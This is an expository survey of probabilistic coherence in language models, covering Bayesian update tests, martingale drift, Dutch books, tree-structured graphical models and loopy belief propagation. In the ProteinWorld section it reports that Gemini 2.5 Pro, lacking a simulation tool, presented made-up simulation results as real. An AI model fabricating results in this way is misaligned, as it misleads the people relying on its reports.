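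| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope of observed on expected | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 / 10.3 | 0.594 / 0.688 | 0.295 / 0.352 | 70.4% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 / 8.0 | 0.658 / 0.739 | 0.381 / 0.457 | 73.8% / 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 / 14.8 | 0.667 / 0.743 | 0.390 / 0.482 | 74.3% / 75.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 / 1.6 | 0.477 / 0.595 | 0.351 / 0.329 | 64.4% / 67.9% |
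| Pythia | 0.2 / 12.0 | 0.505 / 0.681 | 0.340 / 0.396 | 63.7% / 73.7% |

Larger models updated more coherently, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of the parameter count. The BCC also rose significantly with scores on four of six capability benchmarks.

A model can have a high BCC without making updates of the right size. If it always moved exactly half as far as it should, its BCC would still be a perfect 1. The slope measures the size of the updates, and every model's slope was far below the ideal of 1. At the larger Llama model's slope, evidence that should move a probability from 0.50 to 0.75 would move it to about 0.62. Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement. Random error in the expected updates flattens the slope, and Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for evidence to which the models assigned low probability as text. They also acknowledge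 that the probability of a string may be a poor proxy for the belief a model would act on.

They chose a correlation because the squared difference between the two updates favors vague predictions. A model that gives every token the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, and therefore no error. They suspect that this is why Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They did not test larger models or models trained for chat, so it is unknown whether the trend holds for either.

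In other settings, models give evidence too much weight. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on a system for automated scientific discovery, gives an example where a model had a strong prior for a hypothesis but lowered its probability to 0.51 after seeing new evidence, as if it had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74. By contrast, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, found that models predicting flips of a biased coin broadly followed Bayes' rule, and that most of their errors came from bad priors.

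Extreme answers can make this kind of test too easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one of its experiments, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. An infinite ratio implies a posterior of 100% for any nonzero prior, so a matching posterior shows little about how well a model combines its prior with the evidence.

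### When the inconsistent update is better

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Apple, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. It measured each by its *information processing gap*, the deviation from the exact Bayesian update. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the study calculated the exact update from priors and likelihoods that the model itself supplied for four fixed hypotheses. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the final task than the exact ones.

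Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are *misspecified*, meaning that they describe the world wrongly. Applying Bayes' rule correctly to such probabilities can still give a wrong answer. Suppose a model correctly gives rain a probability of 0.50 and a late train a probability of 0.60 on a rainy day, but gives a late train a probability of only 0.05 on a dry day, when the true figure is 0.20. By the model's numbers, a late train is 12 times as likely in rain, so exact updating after a late train gives rain a probability of 0.92, while the correct probability is 0.75. If the model states 0.80 when asked directly, that answer contradicts its other numbers but is much closer to the truth, with an expected Brier score of 0.190, against 0.217 for the exact update.

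A model might well be better at judging directly what a set of symptoms suggests, because people write about that more often than about how frequently those symptoms occur in patients without the disease. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* makes the related point that Bayesian inference is generally suboptimal for prompts unlike the training data, because the model is misspecified.

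The result is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent list of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score in every world. That alternative may change any number on the list, whereas exact updating keeps the prior and likelihoods and replaces only the posterior. In the train example, keeping the 0.80 and raising the chance of a late train on a dry day from 5% to 15% would also make the numbers coherent. Both the posterior and the likelihood would then be closer to the truth than the exact update and its inputs. The Apple result is therefore an argument against always trusting the likelihoods over the direct answer, not against coherence. Potash's comparison also found that neither direct nor assembled answers were consistently better.

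A small gap therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. The statistician Arnold Zellner proposed scoring an update by the information it loses, and *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) explains that his score measures coherence with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth. Chen and colleagues recommend their gap as a diagnostic for systems that use language models to make inferences.

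### Drift in a model's own answers

A tester can also check the martingale property without outside evidence, by letting the model generate data and watching its next prediction. *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reported violations in three experiments on artificial tasks. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

In one experiment, a model was told to answer the same question repeatedly, writing one letter per line. After each answer, the model's token probabilities were used as its prediction for the next one. The model's own answers add no information about the question, so a coherent model's prediction, averaged over many runs, should stay constant. On a commonsense question, the average prediction of Llama 3.1 8B shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled.

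Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift in two ways. They put a few "seed" answers into the prompt, drawn independently by asking the question normally, and they fine-tuned the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones. Both methods reduced drift for Llama and for a second model, OLMo 3 7B, and combining them worked best. The effect on Llama's accuracy and calibration was less straightforward:

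| Method | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, TinyMMLU | ECE, TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Across five seeds, calibration improved on TinyMMLU, a general knowledge test, but worsened on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing martingale violations makes a model more consistent with itself but doesn't ensure calibration.

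They also suggest that the settled prediction is the model's true belief, which it fails to reach at once. This is hard to accept because, in the second row, long runs without seeds gave much less accurate answers than simply asking. Predictions may also settle without any information about the question. Suppose a hat holds one slip marked A and one marked B, and each slip drawn at random is returned with another of the same letter. The chance of drawing A next is 1/2 at first, then 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages 1/2. As the draws continue, the proportion of A's in the hat satisfies the martingale property exactly and eventually settles. A model that tends to repeat its earlier answers could settle similarly.

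A model that violates the martingale property may still predict well. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts that language models systematically violate the property, but argues that they still perform optimally by information-theoretic measures. The "expectation" in the title is an average over the orders in which the evidence could appear. An exact Bayesian would reach the same conclusion from independent observations in any order.

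### Sequential experiments against an oracle

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, an Oxford study from October 2026, tests whether models can keep updating correctly over many observations. In one task, ProteinWorld, a model chooses up to six experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it has. The prompt states the prior and all the relevant probability distributions, so a program (the *oracle*) can calculate the correct posterior. In the other task, Twenty Questions, the model tries to guess an animal. In this task the oracle uses the model's own judgements about the answer to each question for each animal, so the comparison tests self-consistency.

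The study measures the distance between the two posteriors by the *KL divergence*,

Σ oracle probability × ln(oracle probability / model probability)

which penalises a model most for nearly ruling out a hypothesis that the oracle still considers likely.

Without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged substantially within a few experiments. They ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an oracle that chose its own experiments. In a smaller example with four proteins and equal priors, one measurement practically ruled out two proteins and was 29 times as likely under the third as under the fourth, so the correct probabilities for the third and fourth were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and exactly the correct probabilities with it. With reasoning, it also matched the oracle's performance in ProteinWorld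 and stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the likelihoods. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, had no tool to run one, and reported made-up results. It gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When told not to simulate, it gave that protein a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and estimated the probability at 0.266.

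Exact updating performs best here, unlike in the Apple study, largely because ProteinWorld supplies correct probabilities. The model only has to do the calculation, without judging how likely the evidence is. In Twenty Questions the model estimates the likelihoods itself, but whether a given animal swims is presumably easier to judge than most likelihoods in medicine or law.

All the evidence in these tasks also appears in one conversation. To test coherence without that shared context, the study looked for Dutch books in 30 sets of related forecasting questions, ten for each of three rules (complements, nested events and reworded questions). When three models answered each question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half the sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September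 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of Donbas at the end of October, but a 60% chance of controlling at least 70%.

When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of the sets and Gemma in only one of the 30. The rates for separate conversations partly reflect randomness in how the models chose their words, because even the smallest deviation counted. A few rewordings also changed the meaning slightly, since a court can "block" a rule without "striking it down". None of this explains why the probabilities for Taiwan added up to 123%.

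The researchers attribute the difference to models not keeping a shared set of beliefs across conversations. A model can update correctly on evidence in one conversation and answer in the next as if it had never seen that evidence. They recommend that systems for scientific work store the current probabilities explicitly and carry them from one conversation to the next.

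## Why local agreement is enough on a tree

If the questions form a tree, checking small groups of answers is enough to show that the whole set is coherent. Suppose a tester asks a model for the probability of each of many propositions, and for the probability that certain pairs are both true. The test can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each proposition and a line for each pair. If the graph has no loops and the answers for each connected pair are coherent, then all the answers are coherent together. The proof comes from the theory of *graphical models*, which build a large joint distribution out of small tables.

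### Graphical models

In *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, written in the mid-1980s, Pearl (2013) argues that neither people nor machines need a table of every possible world, because most things depend directly on only a few others. He represents knowledge with a *Bayesian network*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable (a quantity with several possible values, such as true and false) has a small table giving its probabilities for each combination of its direct causes' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of a world.

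For Ana's morning, with arrows from rain to the train and from the train to the meeting, this gives

P(rain, late, missed) = P(rain) × P(late | rain) × P(missed | late) = 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.15

The last factor doesn't involve rain. In the original table, Ana misses half her meetings when the train is late and a tenth when it is on time, whether or not it is raining. Rain and missing a meeting are therefore *conditionally independent* given the train, meaning that once Ana knows whether the train is late, she can learn nothing more about the meeting from the weather. They are still dependent overall, since she misses 34% of meetings on rainy days and 18% on dry ones.

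Conditional independence reduces the number of probabilities we have to specify. For three propositions, the network needs five, whereas the full table needs seven (the eighth follows because all eight add up to 1). For a chain of 30 propositions, the network needs 59 and the full table needs over a billion.

Two variables are independent, given some others, if the others block every path between them in the graph. Pearl notes an exception where two arrows meet at the same variable. For example, rain and strikes both delay trains but may be independent at first. Once Ana learns that the train is late, news of a strike makes rain less likely because the strike already explains the delay.

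Not every relation has a natural direction. Kersting, Ahmadi and Natarajan (2012), in *Counting Belief Propagation*, use the more general form

P(x) = (1/Z) × Π f_k(x_k)

Each *factor* f_k is a function that gives a non-negative weight to each combination of values of a few variables. Dividing by Z, the total weight of all the worlds, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A *factor graph* shows variables as circles and factors as squares, with a line from each factor to each variable it involves. A Bayesian network is the special case where the factors are conditional probabilities and Z is 1.

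### Turning answers into tables

A tester can also treat a set of questions as a graph, with links between the pairs the tester asked about. These links don't have to match causes in the world, and the guarantee doesn't assume that the model believes in any particular causes.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 to rain, 0.40 to a late train, 0.26 to a missed meeting, 0.30 to "rain and a late train" and 0.20 to "a late train and a missed meeting". We can find the remaining entries in both pair tables by subtraction. For example, the probability of rain and a punctual train must be 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

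| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Dry | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| | | |
| Meeting missed | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Meeting made | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Pair tables are *locally consistent* if each table's entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, and any two tables that share a variable give the same probabilities for it. Both tables here give a late train a probability of 0.40.

If the tester asks about each proposition only once, the tables agree on shared variables because the tester computes every table from the same answers. The tester then only has to check that no entry is negative, which amounts to the conjunction bounds that Paleka and colleagues used. A tree of 30 propositions has 29 links, so the tester needs 59 answers and checks four simple inequalities per link, instead of solving a linear program with a billion constraints. If the tester asks for every entry of every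 table separately, the tester must also check that each table sums to one and that the tables agree on shared variables.

### Joining the tables

For the chain from rain to the meeting, the joint distribution is

P(rain, train, meeting) = P(rain, train) × P(train, meeting) / P(train)

The world in which all three propositions are true gets 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.15. The other seven worlds also get the probabilities they had in the original table.

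The formula for any tree is

p(x) = Π_links b_ij(x_i, x_j) / Π_variables b_i(x_i)^(d_i − 1)

where b_ij is the table for a linked pair, b_i is the table for a single variable, and d_i is the number of links that variable has. The train has two links, so the formula divides by its table once. Rain and the meeting have one link each, so it doesn't divide by theirs at all.

To prove that this is a genuine joint distribution with the right pair tables:

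1. No world gets a negative probability, because every table entry is at least zero. (If a single-variable entry is zero, the matching pair entries are zero too, and the world gets probability zero.)
2. Every tree has a *leaf*, a variable with only one link. Call it L and its neighbour K. L appears in the formula only in b_KL, and dividing this by one copy of b_K gives the probability of L given K. Adding over the values of L gives b_K / b_K = 1, because the pair table agrees with K's own table.
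3. What remains is the same formula for the tree without L. Removing leaves one at a time eventually leaves a single pair, and the formula is then just that pair's table, which adds up to 1. So the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1.
4. Any pair can be the last one left, so the joint distribution reproduces every pair table.

Step 2 relies on local consistency, because if two tables disagreed about K, the sum over L would not always be 1. The argument needs a tree because a loop has no leaf to remove. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove a more general result by working in the opposite direction, starting with one table and joining the others to it one at a time. On a tree, the tables can be ordered so that each new one shares a single variable with the earlier ones and can always be joined to them.

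If each link fails only slightly, the whole tree also fails only slightly. In the earlier example, where the model gave rain 0.90, a late train 0.80 and both 0.50, the tester can repair the link by raising "both" to 0.70, without changing the single answers that other links use. This change of 0.20 is three times the link's arbitrage profit of 0.067, and no link needs a change larger than three times its profit. So the arbitrage profit for a whole tree of such answers is at most three times the largest profit on any one link, regardless of the tree's size.

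### What the answers leave open

The tree formula gives one coherent joint distribution, but there are usually many others with the same pair tables. In Ana's case, the model's answers don't include the probability that it rains and she misses the meeting. The probability of a late train is 0.40, of a late train and rain 0.30, and of a late train and a missed meeting 0.20, so the probability of all three is between 0.10 and 0.20. The probability of rain, an on-time train and a missed meeting is between 0 and 0.06. Any answer from 0.10 to 0.26 is therefore coherent with the other five. The tree formula gives 0.17.

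Atserias and Kolaitis give an example in which the tables constrain the joint distribution even less. If B never varies, and A and C are each true half the time, the A–B and B–C tables don't determine whether A and C tend to match, so infinitely many joint distributions have these tables.

Among all the possibilities, the tree formula picks the one with the greatest *entropy*, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Atserias and Kolaitis give a short proof for two tables. Let p be the distribution from the formula for a chain A–B–C, and let q be any other distribution with the same pair tables. Then

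−Σ q ln p = −Σ q ln b_AB − Σ q ln b_BC + Σ q ln b_B

Each term on the right depends on q only through a table that p and q share. Replacing q with p in front of each logarithm therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so it equals the entropy of p. The entropy of q is at most −Σ q ln p by a standard inequality, so it can't exceed the entropy of p. The same argument works for larger trees.

Maximum entropy is a reasonable default for filling in a missing answer because it adds no dependence beyond what the stated answers require, but it is still an assumption. Suppose Ana walks from the station to the office, and rain slows her down even when the train is on time. Then rain and the meeting are not independent given the train, and the formula's answer will be too low.

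The formula gives Ana a 0.17 / 0.50 = 34% chance of missing the meeting when it rains. A direct answer of 45% from the model would still be consistent with its other answers, as would any value from 20% to 52%. The difference from 34% would show only that the model's answers don't treat rain and the meeting as independent given the train. To determine this probability, a tester has to ask about rain and the meeting together, which turns the chain into a triangle, where the guarantee no longer holds.

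### Larger groups and Vorob'ev's theorem

Some natural questions involve three or more propositions at once, such as how rain and a strike jointly affect the train. The tester has a table for each group of propositions, and requires any two tables to give the same probabilities for the propositions they share, both individually and in combination.

The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out when pairwise agreement between tables guarantees that they fit a single joint distribution. He stated the theorem in 1959 and published a proof in 1962, according to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), a review of a related problem in quantum physics. In the version given by Atserias and Kolaitis, the guarantee holds if and only if the groups are *acyclic*. This means that the groups can be arranged in a tree, called a *join tree*, so that those containing any given proposition form a connected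 part of the tree. Database researchers proved the corresponding theorem for tables of records in 1983, apparently without knowing about Vorob'ev's work.

There is a simple procedure for testing whether groups are acyclic. Delete any proposition that appears in only one group, delete any group that is contained in another, and repeat. The groups are acyclic if everything disappears. Take these three groups:

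- rain, strike, late train
- late train, missed meeting
- missed meeting, lost contract

Rain and the strike appear only in the first group, so the procedure removes both. The first group now contains only the late train, which is also in the second group, so the procedure removes the first group too. The same steps remove everything else. But the procedure can't start on the three pairs formed from rain, train and meeting, because every proposition is in two pairs and no pair contains another.

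The "only if" part of the theorem implies that, for any arrangement that isn't acyclic, some tables agree pairwise but fit no joint distribution. A particular model's answers may still be coherent, but pairwise agreement doesn't prove it.

A tester can sometimes restore the guarantee by asking about larger groups. If the model gives probabilities for all eight combinations of rain, train and meeting, that one group contains all three pairs, so the triangle is no longer a problem. *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) states the theorem for *chordal* graphs, in which every loop of four or more variables has a link across it. If each fully connected group has a table and the tables agree, a joint distribution exists. Adding links can make any graph chordal, but a table doubles in size with each proposition added to its group, and the graph's treewidth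 determines how large the groups must be.

### Belief propagation

The tree formula starts from the probabilities of single variables and pairs. Often one has the factors instead and wants the probabilities. *Belief propagation* computes them by passing messages between neighbouring variables and factors. Each message is a list of weights, one for each value of the variable. As Kersting and colleagues give the rules, a variable X multiplies the messages from its other factors and sends the result to factor f:

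μ_X→f(x) = Π_(h ≠ f) μ_h→X(x)

The factor multiplies its own weights by the messages from its other variables, and adds over those variables' values:

μ_f→X(x) = Σ f(x, y, ...) × Π_(Y ≠ X) μ_Y→f(y)

The *belief* for X is the product of all the messages that reach it, scaled so that the total is 1:

b(x) ∝ Π_f μ_f→X(x)

Consider a chain of three propositions, A–B–C. Each link has a factor that gives weight 4 if its two propositions have the same truth value and weight 1 otherwise. Evidence about A favours true over false by 0.8 to 0.2, and there is no evidence about B or C.

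| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Message to B | 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.4 | 1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 |
| Message to C | 4 × 3.4 + 1 × 1.6 = 15.2 | 1 × 3.4 + 4 × 1.6 = 9.8 |

Dividing by the totals gives probabilities of 3.4 / 5 = 0.68 for B and 15.2 / 25 = 0.608 for C. The messages in the other direction weight true and false equally, because there is no evidence at that end, so A stays at 0.80. The influence of the evidence fades with distance. The probabilities exceed one half by 0.30 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.108 for C, and each excess is 0.6 times the one before it.

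These results are exact. C is true in four of the eight worlds. Those four have weights of 12.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which add up to 15.2, out of a total of 25 for all eight worlds.

The probabilities are exact only if each message leaves out the evidence that came from its recipient. If B's reply to A included the evidence from A, that evidence would be counted twice, and A's probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.86 without any new information. Pearl writes that this worry had put researchers off such methods, because a stronger belief in a hypothesis raises the expectation of its effects, which might then seem to support the hypothesis further. On a tree, separating the messages by source prevents this circular reasoning, and the messages stop changing after a number of steps proportional to the longest path in the tree. In a graph with loops, a message can travel around a loop and be treated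 as new evidence when it returns to its starting point.

Belief propagation also produces a table for each linked pair, by multiplying the link's factor by the messages from both sides. In the example, the probability that A and B are both true is 0.64, and the probability that B and C are both true is 0.544. Both tables give B a probability of 0.68, so they are locally consistent, and the tree formula recovers the joint distribution. The world where all three are true gets 0.64 × 0.544 / 0.68 = 0.512, which matches its weight of 12.8 out of 25.

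Textbooks on graphical models often call tables that agree in this way "calibrated". That is a different sense of the word, and such tables can be badly wrong about how often events occur.

### Can transformers learn this?

Modern language models are *transformers*, networks whose layers repeatedly combine information from different positions in a text. This design does not guarantee that their answers follow belief propagation, but small transformers can learn to imitate it.

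Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated sequences from a tree. One of four symbols at the root produced two child symbols at random, each child produced two more, and so on for four generations. A transformer received only the last generation of 16 symbols and had to predict either the root or a hidden symbol among the 16. Because the tree was known, belief propagation gave the exact probabilities to compare with the transformer's predictions.

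After training, the transformer's probabilities for hidden symbols closely matched the exact ones, even though it had been trained only on the correct symbols, not on probabilities. On random sequences unlike the training data, the match was looser but still strong. On data with different correlations from the training data, transformers were as accurate as belief propagation that still assumed the training correlations, although this was no longer the best strategy. A transformer that had learned some other accurate method would be less likely to fail in the same way.

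The network's layers also worked roughly as expected. Early layers combined neighbouring symbols, later layers combined larger blocks, and probes could recover more distant ancestors from later layers. Ordinary message passing would need eight steps here, four up the tree and four down, but the transformer had only four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that, in theory, four layers can be enough if the network stores extra information at each position. They don't claim the trained network uses exactly this method.

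*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) states a theorem that, for any tree-structured factor graph, some setting of a transformer's weights performs belief propagation exactly, given at least as many passes as the length of the tree's longest path. It also reports that a trained transformer matched the correct probabilities to three decimal places on factor graphs outside its training data. Its claim that the longest path determines how deep the network must be seems too strong, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues needed only half as many layers as message-passing steps. The theorem doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text acquires such weights.

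Ordinary text differs from these experiments because related facts often appear in different documents. An article about France may name its capital without describing the climate there, which is covered in the article about Paris. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, ask when it helps a model to reason through such intermediate facts. If B makes A and C conditionally independent, then

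P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

so a model can work out the relation between A and C even if it has never seen them together. They prove that for a chain, a model trained only on neighbouring pairs has a smaller systematic error if it goes through the intermediate variables than if it answers directly. (The proof assumes a particular training objective that also pulls the model toward equal probabilities.)

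They then trained small transformers on ten artificial Bayesian networks, each with 100 variables and 100 links. These are not trees, since 100 variables can have at most 99 links without forming a loop. Each training example showed a few variables from one neighbourhood of the network, and certain pairs never appeared together. For those pairs, the models were more accurate if they first generated values for other variables, and they could choose useful ones themselves. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, and intermediate steps helped little when the training examples showed almost all the variables at once. If the neighbourhoods came from a different network, so that variables seen together had little influence on each other, the models did not reliably learn the individual steps.

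When direct answers were wrong, they tended to be too close to the target's overall probability, as if the model had ignored the condition. A coherence check may not detect this error. In Ana's case, a model that ignored the rain would give a missed meeting a probability of 0.26 instead of the correct 0.34, but 0.26 is still within the coherent range of 0.20 to 0.52.

Large models can also do this kind of inference as explicit arithmetic. In *How do language models solve Bayesian network inference?*, a blog post from January 2026, seven reasoning models received all the probability tables of a four-variable network with a loop and answered one question about it. All seven were correct. According to the post's analysis of their reasoning, six summed over the full joint distribution, which would become impractical with a few dozen variables. GPT-5.2 seems to have first fixed the value of one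 variable, which left a tree. One question is a very small test, and it tested whether the models could calculate with given probabilities, not whether their own would be locally consistent.

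## What goes wrong when the graph has loops

If the linked questions form a loop, the answers for small groups of questions can agree wherever the groups overlap and still fit no joint distribution. Belief propagation, the message-passing algorithm that is exact on trees, also makes errors on graphs with loops because it can count the same evidence more than once.

### An impossible triangle

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, will each vote yes or no. A model gives each judge a probability of 0.50 of voting yes, and gives each pair a probability of 0.90 of voting differently. These answers determine the table for A and B:

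| | B votes yes | B votes no |
|---|---|---|
| A votes yes | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A votes no | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The tables for the other two pairs are identical. No entry is negative, each table adds up to 1, and all the tables give each judge a 0.50 chance of voting yes. The answers therefore pass every local check.

But no joint distribution fits them. There are only two ways to vote, so at least two of the three judges must agree, and at most two of the three pairs can differ. The three probabilities of differing therefore can't add up to more than 2, but the model's add up to 2.70. A bettor can sell one unit bet on each pair differing, collect 2.70 and pay out at most 2. This guarantees a profit of at least 0.70 on three bets, or 0.233 per unit staked.

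Any two of the three tables are compatible, because two links form a chain. If A usually differs from B and B usually differs from C, then A and C usually agree. The conflict arises only with the third table, in which A and C usually differ.

The guaranteed profit depends on how the tester words the questions. If the tester asks for the probability that both judges in a pair vote yes (0.05) instead of the probability that they differ, the pair tables are the same but the Dutch book needs six bets. The bettor sells a bet on each judge voting yes and, for each pair, buys a bet on both judges voting yes. The guaranteed profit is 0.35 / 6 = 0.058 per unit, a quarter of the earlier figure.

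Loops also matter when the links are positive. In the example of Ana's morning, the model gave 0.40 to a late train, 0.30 to "rain and a late train" and 0.20 to "a late train and a missed meeting". Suppose it gives only 0.05 to "rain and a missed meeting". Any value from 0 to 0.26 passes the pair checks, but the first three answers together require at least 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.10. A bettor can sell the bets on "rain and late" and "late and missed" for 0.50, buy those on "late" and "rain and missed" for 0.45, and gain at least 0.05 whatever happens.

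### The cycle inequality

The same general rule applies to both examples. In any loop of propositions, the number of links where the truth value changes must be even, because the loop ends at the value it started with.

Write d_ij for the stated probability that propositions i and j have different truth values. If the tester asked about conjunctions, this is P(i) + P(j) − 2P(i and j). Now pick any odd number of links in the loop and call this set F. The links in F can't be the only ones that change, because that would make the number of changes odd. So in every world, either some link in F doesn't change or some link outside F does. Averaging over worlds gives the *cycle inequality*:

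Σ_(links in F) d_ij − Σ_(other links in the loop) d_ij ≤ |F| − 1

where |F| is the number of links in F. For a triangle with all three links in F, this says that the three probabilities of differing add up to at most 2, which the judges violate. With one link in F, it says that A and C can't differ more often than A and B plus B and C. Ana's answers violate this version. Rain and a missed meeting differ with probability 0.66, while the other two pairs differ with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.26, which add up to 0.56.

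A loop of n links has 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these inequalities, but a tester needs to check only the strictest one. To find it, the tester puts every link with d_ij above one half into F. If F then has an even number of links, the tester takes the link whose d_ij is closest to one half and removes it from F if it is there, or adds it if it is not.

Longer loops leave more room. In a loop with an odd number n of links, each with a 0.90 chance of differing, at most n − 1 can differ. The sure profit per unit is

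(0.9n − (n − 1)) / n = 1/n − 0.1

| Links in the loop | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.011 |
| 11 | none |

In a loop with an odd number of links, one matching pair is enough to make the number of changes even. With 11 links, the model's answers imply 1.1 matching pairs on average, so they don't conflict. Stronger links cause conflicts in longer loops. If each pair differs with probability 0.99, the probabilities conflict in every odd loop of up to 99 links.

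For a graph with a single loop, the pair checks and the cycle inequalities together guarantee coherence, but in denser graphs they may not. Suppose five judges each have a 0.50 chance of voting yes, and a model gives every pair a 2/3 chance of differing. The three probabilities in any triangle add up to 2, the maximum allowed, and longer loops are below their limits. But five judges can split at most three to two, so at most six of the ten pairs can differ. The model's answers imply an average of 6.67 differing pairs, so someone betting against the model can make a sure profit of 0.067 per unit.

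### Counting the same evidence twice

*Loopy belief propagation* applies the usual message rules to a graph with loops. In the earlier chain A–B–C, each link gives weight 4 if its two propositions agree and 1 if they don't, and the evidence about A gives true a weight of 0.8 and false a weight of 0.2. Adding a third link between A and C, with the same weights as the other two, creates a loop.

The exact answers are easy to find by listing the eight worlds. The links give each world a weight of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 if all three propositions agree and 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 otherwise. After including the evidence about A, the weights sum to 76. The worlds where A is true have a total weight of 60.8, and those where B is true have 56. So P(A) = 60.8/76 = 0.800 and P(B) = P(C) = 56/76 = 0.737.

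Belief propagation starts with neutral messages and updates them all in each round:

| Round | Belief in A | Belief in B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.871 | 0.767 |
| 6 | 0.878 | 0.796 |
| Final | 0.879 | 0.799 |
| Exact | 0.800 | 0.737 |

In the first round, B receives a message from A. In the second, B also receives a message from C, which only passes on the evidence C got from A, but the algorithm combines the two messages as if they were independent. In the third round, the evidence returns to A through both B and C and raises A's probability from 0.800 to 0.871, even though the problem contains no evidence beyond the original evidence about A.

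The final values solve a quadratic equation. Each message has weights for true and false that add up to 1 after scaling, and we describe it by the first weight minus the second. The evidence about A has a difference of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Passing through a link multiplies the difference by (4 − 1) / (4 + 1), which is also 0.6. Two messages with differences s and u combine into one with difference (s + u) / (1 + su).

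Let t be the difference in A's message to B. B passes 0.6t on to C, and C passes 0.36t back to A. A combines this with its own evidence and sends the result to B through the link. (It does the same in the other direction round the triangle.) When the messages stop changing,

t = 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.36t) / (1 + 0.216t)

which rearranges to 0.216t² + 0.784t − 0.36 = 0 and gives t = 0.412. C's message to A then has a difference of 0.148, or odds of 1.349 to 1, and B sends A the same message. A's final odds are 4 × 1.349² = 7.28, which is a probability of 0.879. B combines odds of 2.403 from A and 1.657 from C into 3.98, or 0.799.

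### Correcting a single loop

Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, explains these errors by unwrapping the loop. After a given number of rounds, the belief in B is the exact answer for a different graph, a longer chain in which copies of A, B and C repeat on both sides of B and each copy of A has its own copy of the evidence.

For a single loop of true-or-false variables, Weiss shows how to recover the exact answer. Let r be the factor by which the changes in the messages shrink with each full trip round the loop, with a negative sign if the changes also reverse direction. Then

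exact probability − 0.5 = (1 − r) / (1 + r) × (belief − 0.5)

In the triangle, r is 0.117, so the correction multiplies each belief's distance from one half by 0.791. This turns 0.879 into 0.800 and 0.799 into 0.737. The formula also implies that the error is small when convergence is fast, and that beliefs inside the loop always end up on the correct side of one half.

The beliefs are overconfident if r is positive, as it is here, and too cautious if r is negative. Suppose the three links give weight 4 to *disagreement* instead. Evidence that A is true reverses on each of the three links, so it returns to A as evidence that A is false. Loopy belief propagation lowers the belief in A from 0.800 to 0.718, although the exact probability is still 0.800.

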